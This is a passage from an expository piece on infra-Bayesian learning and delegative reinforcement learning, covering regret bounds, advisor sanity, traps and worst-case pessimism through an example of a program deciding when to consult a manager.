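An 80% floor on her accuracy would not be useful for dismissals if a wrong one scored −1,000. Asking would then have a worst case of 0.8 − 200 = −199.2, and the program would do better to leave the draft unsent. Asking is worthwhile only if the guaranteed rate is above about 99.9%. The floor also has to apply to every question, because if she were right only 80% of the time on average, her mistakes could all be about dismissals. The program can learn her accuracy only on questions where it eventually finds out the right answer. It can check her answers about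 a contract, but not about what she wants, because it has no independent record of that.

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy argued for partial hypotheses because computing resources are limited. Christiano had pointed out that the simplest accurate predictor that runs on a given computer might reason about which aspects of reality matter, although reality itself need not work that way. Kosoy replied that the result should be an infra-Bayesian hypothesis covering only what "can be modeled within the given computing resources". Earlier in the thread, Christiano had said he was "fairly uncertain" whether infra-Bayesianism would handle non-realizable problems.

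### What delegative learning assumes about the advisor

An earlier line of Kosoy's work used partial assumptions about a human to avoid traps, the mistakes that permanently destroy value. In Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can hand any decision to an advisor, see what the advisor does and learn from it. The theorem requires the advisor to be "ε-sane", which means two things:

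- The advisor never takes an action that leads into a trap.
- In every situation, the advisor takes some action that is best in the long run with a probability above ε.

If ε is 0.1, a manager could choose badly 90% of the time, as long as her bad choices did no permanent harm. Always deferring to her might therefore earn very little, so the agent has to learn to do better than she does.

The agent uses Thompson sampling, acting on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action must be safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. It then updates each hypothesis's weight based on what happens and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls too low.

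Kosoy's guarantee depends on the discount factor γ, which determines how much the agent values later rewards. An agent plans roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Its regret, scaled so that the maximum is 1, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)^(1/4). If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, its regret falls to a tenth and it delegates ten times as many decisions, though these are a much smaller share of the decisions it makes over that longer period.

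The agent still needs a full model despite these assumptions about the advisor. Each of Kosoy's hypotheses combines an exact description of the environment with an exact policy for the advisor, and the theorem assumes that the true pair is among a finite number of them (realizability). The agent uses these policies to update its weights on the hypotheses. Sanity ensures that the advisor's choices are informative about safety, but the agent needs realizability to interpret them.

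The regret bound also contains a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, that factor is about 32,000. Ignoring an unspecified constant, the bound then falls below 1 only if the agent plans more than 10^18 steps ahead.

The assumption of sanity replaced a stronger one. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* required an advisor who knows both the environment and the goal and who is more likely to choose better actions. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* weakened this to roughly the two conditions above and allowed for "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal become unreliable. A manager who sometimes approves a draft unread so she can go home would not meet even this weaker requirement. According to the post, it is still unrealistic for humans because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe.

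### New results on learning from partial hypotheses

Since 2024, researchers have proved regret bounds for learners whose hypotheses are credal sets. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options, each with its own unknown credal set. In every round, an adversary picks the actual distribution from the chosen option's set. Regret is how much less the learner earns than it could have guaranteed by knowing the true sets but not the adversary's choices.

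Appel and Kosoy extended this to a much wider range of problems. They defined a measure of how hard it is to find a choice that either yields high reward or helps to tell the hypotheses apart. Its size determines whether a class of hypotheses can be learned with regret that grows as a power of the number of rounds, with an exponent below 1. Their algorithm forecasts by imitating a prediction market, but is not computationally efficient.

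Learning can also require a lot of data. For problems that restart after every H steps, with S states and A actions, Appel and Kosoy's bound on total regret over T episodes grows as H√(S³AT). With 10 steps per episode, 100 states and 2 actions, the bound guarantees average regret below 1 per episode only after about 200 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a computer can handle efficiently. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the learner's choice to the average outcome. The equations may fix some aspects of the outcome and leave others to the adversary. A simple version of the learner works in four steps:

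1. It keeps a region of the combinations of choice and average outcome that it currently considers possible.
2. If the region allows no outcome at all for some option, it tries that option. Otherwise, it picks the option with the best worst case.
3. It repeats the option many times and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the region, it enlarges the region to include it.

The learner never has to discover everything the true hypothesis allows. If the adversary never uses some of its freedom, not knowing about that freedom does not add to the learner's regret. In this version, regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), or 10,000 for a million rounds. Kosoy and Pathak's full algorithm reduces this to about √T, or 1,000, again apart from constants and logarithms, and no algorithm can do substantially better.

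They also showed that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so an efficient method for any of them would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. The efficient case is narrow. For example, if the only outcome is whether the manager's answer is right, the equations can fix her accuracy exactly or leave it open, but cannot express "at least 80%".

These bounds also assume that the same hypothesis holds in every round or episode. If one serious mistake made the manager stop answering carefully, the 80% floor would no longer hold and the guarantee would lapse. Matolcsi notes that infra-Bayesianism does not try to solve the problem of traps, which delegation addresses.

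Some researchers have started to build such agents. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), an agent that plans by lowest expected value does better than classical agents in the worst case. Such an agent is designed for the worst case, so this result is weak evidence about how it would do with an ordinary manager.

### How detailed the statements must be

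Matolcsi judged the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners "pretty weak", partly because the policy that fails on alternating observations can still have low regret. Suppose every hypothesis gives only a range for the probability of a complaint, the same range each day. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the worst case is a complaint every day, for an average loss of 10. To keep the program using the slow format, an adversary would have to skip the complaint every second day, which would lower the average loss to 5 + 1 = 6. The policy's flaw therefore doesn't affect its worst case, and its regret stays low.

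A more detailed hypothesis removes the flaw. If the class includes the statement that nobody complains on even days, the loss from the quick format under that statement is at most 5 a day, while the loss from the flawed policy can be 6. A learner with low regret can then no longer follow the flawed policy.

The statement doesn't need to describe the whole pattern, whereas an ordinary hypothesis would have to give a probability for every day. Suppose complaints come on exactly those days whose number is not divisible by any square above 1, which is about 60.8% of days. It is then true that no complaints come on days divisible by 4 or 9. This partial statement doesn't specify what happens on the other two-thirds of days, so a program that always used the quick format would lose at most 6.67 a day. A policy that used the slow format throughout the full pattern would lose 6.08 + 1 = 7.08. The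 partial statement is therefore enough to rule that policy out, even though it doesn't cover all the days divisible by 25 or 49.

Matolcsi considers this a real improvement on classical theory but suspects that an agent would still need a very broad class of very detailed statements. His example is an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns it. Several good things then happen that none of its hypotheses explain. Under each hypothesis, an adversary could have prevented them and would have gained by doing so. The worst case therefore never produces this history, so low regret places no limit on what the agent does next, and it could touch the stove again. In the same way, after unexplained praise from the manager, the program might no longer be guaranteed to act on what it had learned about dismissals.

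One proposed remedy is to add statements that everything the hypothesis doesn't describe causes at most a certain loss on average. Matolcsi objects that such a statement needs a time frame. If the period is fixed, a long enough run of bad luck will refute the statement. If the average covers the agent's whole life, the hypothesis will depend on how far ahead the agent plans, and the agent might have to spend half its life testing it.

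Kosoy replied in the comments that the agent would touch the stove only to explore, as early chemists did with unfamiliar substances. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already burned its hand many times. Kosoy then argued that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis favoured doing so, and she looked for a stricter standard that would rule out the behaviour. She withdrew her first proposal after noticing that a statement and a more specific version of it can both be true while no single policy is best for both. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may always have to keep exploring. That is a reasonable answer for stoves, but a manager would not want a program to keep testing whether she objects to unread dismissals.

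Kosoy thought it natural to assume that some prior is both detailed enough and feasible to compute with. She cited deep learning as evidence that simple algorithms can be capable in many fields. Her later work with Pathak supports this assumption only weakly, because small extensions of the case they could solve efficiently are NP-hard.

### The price of assuming the worst

Worst-case choice can also be needlessly pessimistic. Suppose an ordinary quizmaster replaced Omega and tossed a coin to choose the question. Ingrid would give up an expected gain of 50 over 1,000 rounds by refusing every bet. That is much less than the 475 Bob would lose over the same number of rounds against Omega, but she may miss out on that gain every time she meets someone harmless.

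She can avoid most of this loss if her class also includes the hypothesis that the question is chosen at random. The learner in Kosoy and Pathak's paper is pessimistic within its current guess but optimistic in choosing what to try. It picks the option that looks best and corrects its guess if the results are worse than expected. Such a learner would try betting, then continue if it faced the quizmaster and stop if it faced Omega. It assumes the worst only about matters that none of its plausible hypotheses specifies.

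For an overseer, those matters could include the most important decisions. Suppose no hypothesis sets a lower bound on how reliable the manager's judgement about dismissals is. The program can ask her, with a worst case of −1, or settle the matter itself and lose exactly 0.5. Under the worst-case rule, it doesn't ask. A statement that she is right at least 80% of the time would reverse the choice, because asking would then be worth at least 0.6. The designer would have to include that statement in the class, and it would have to be true of the manager.
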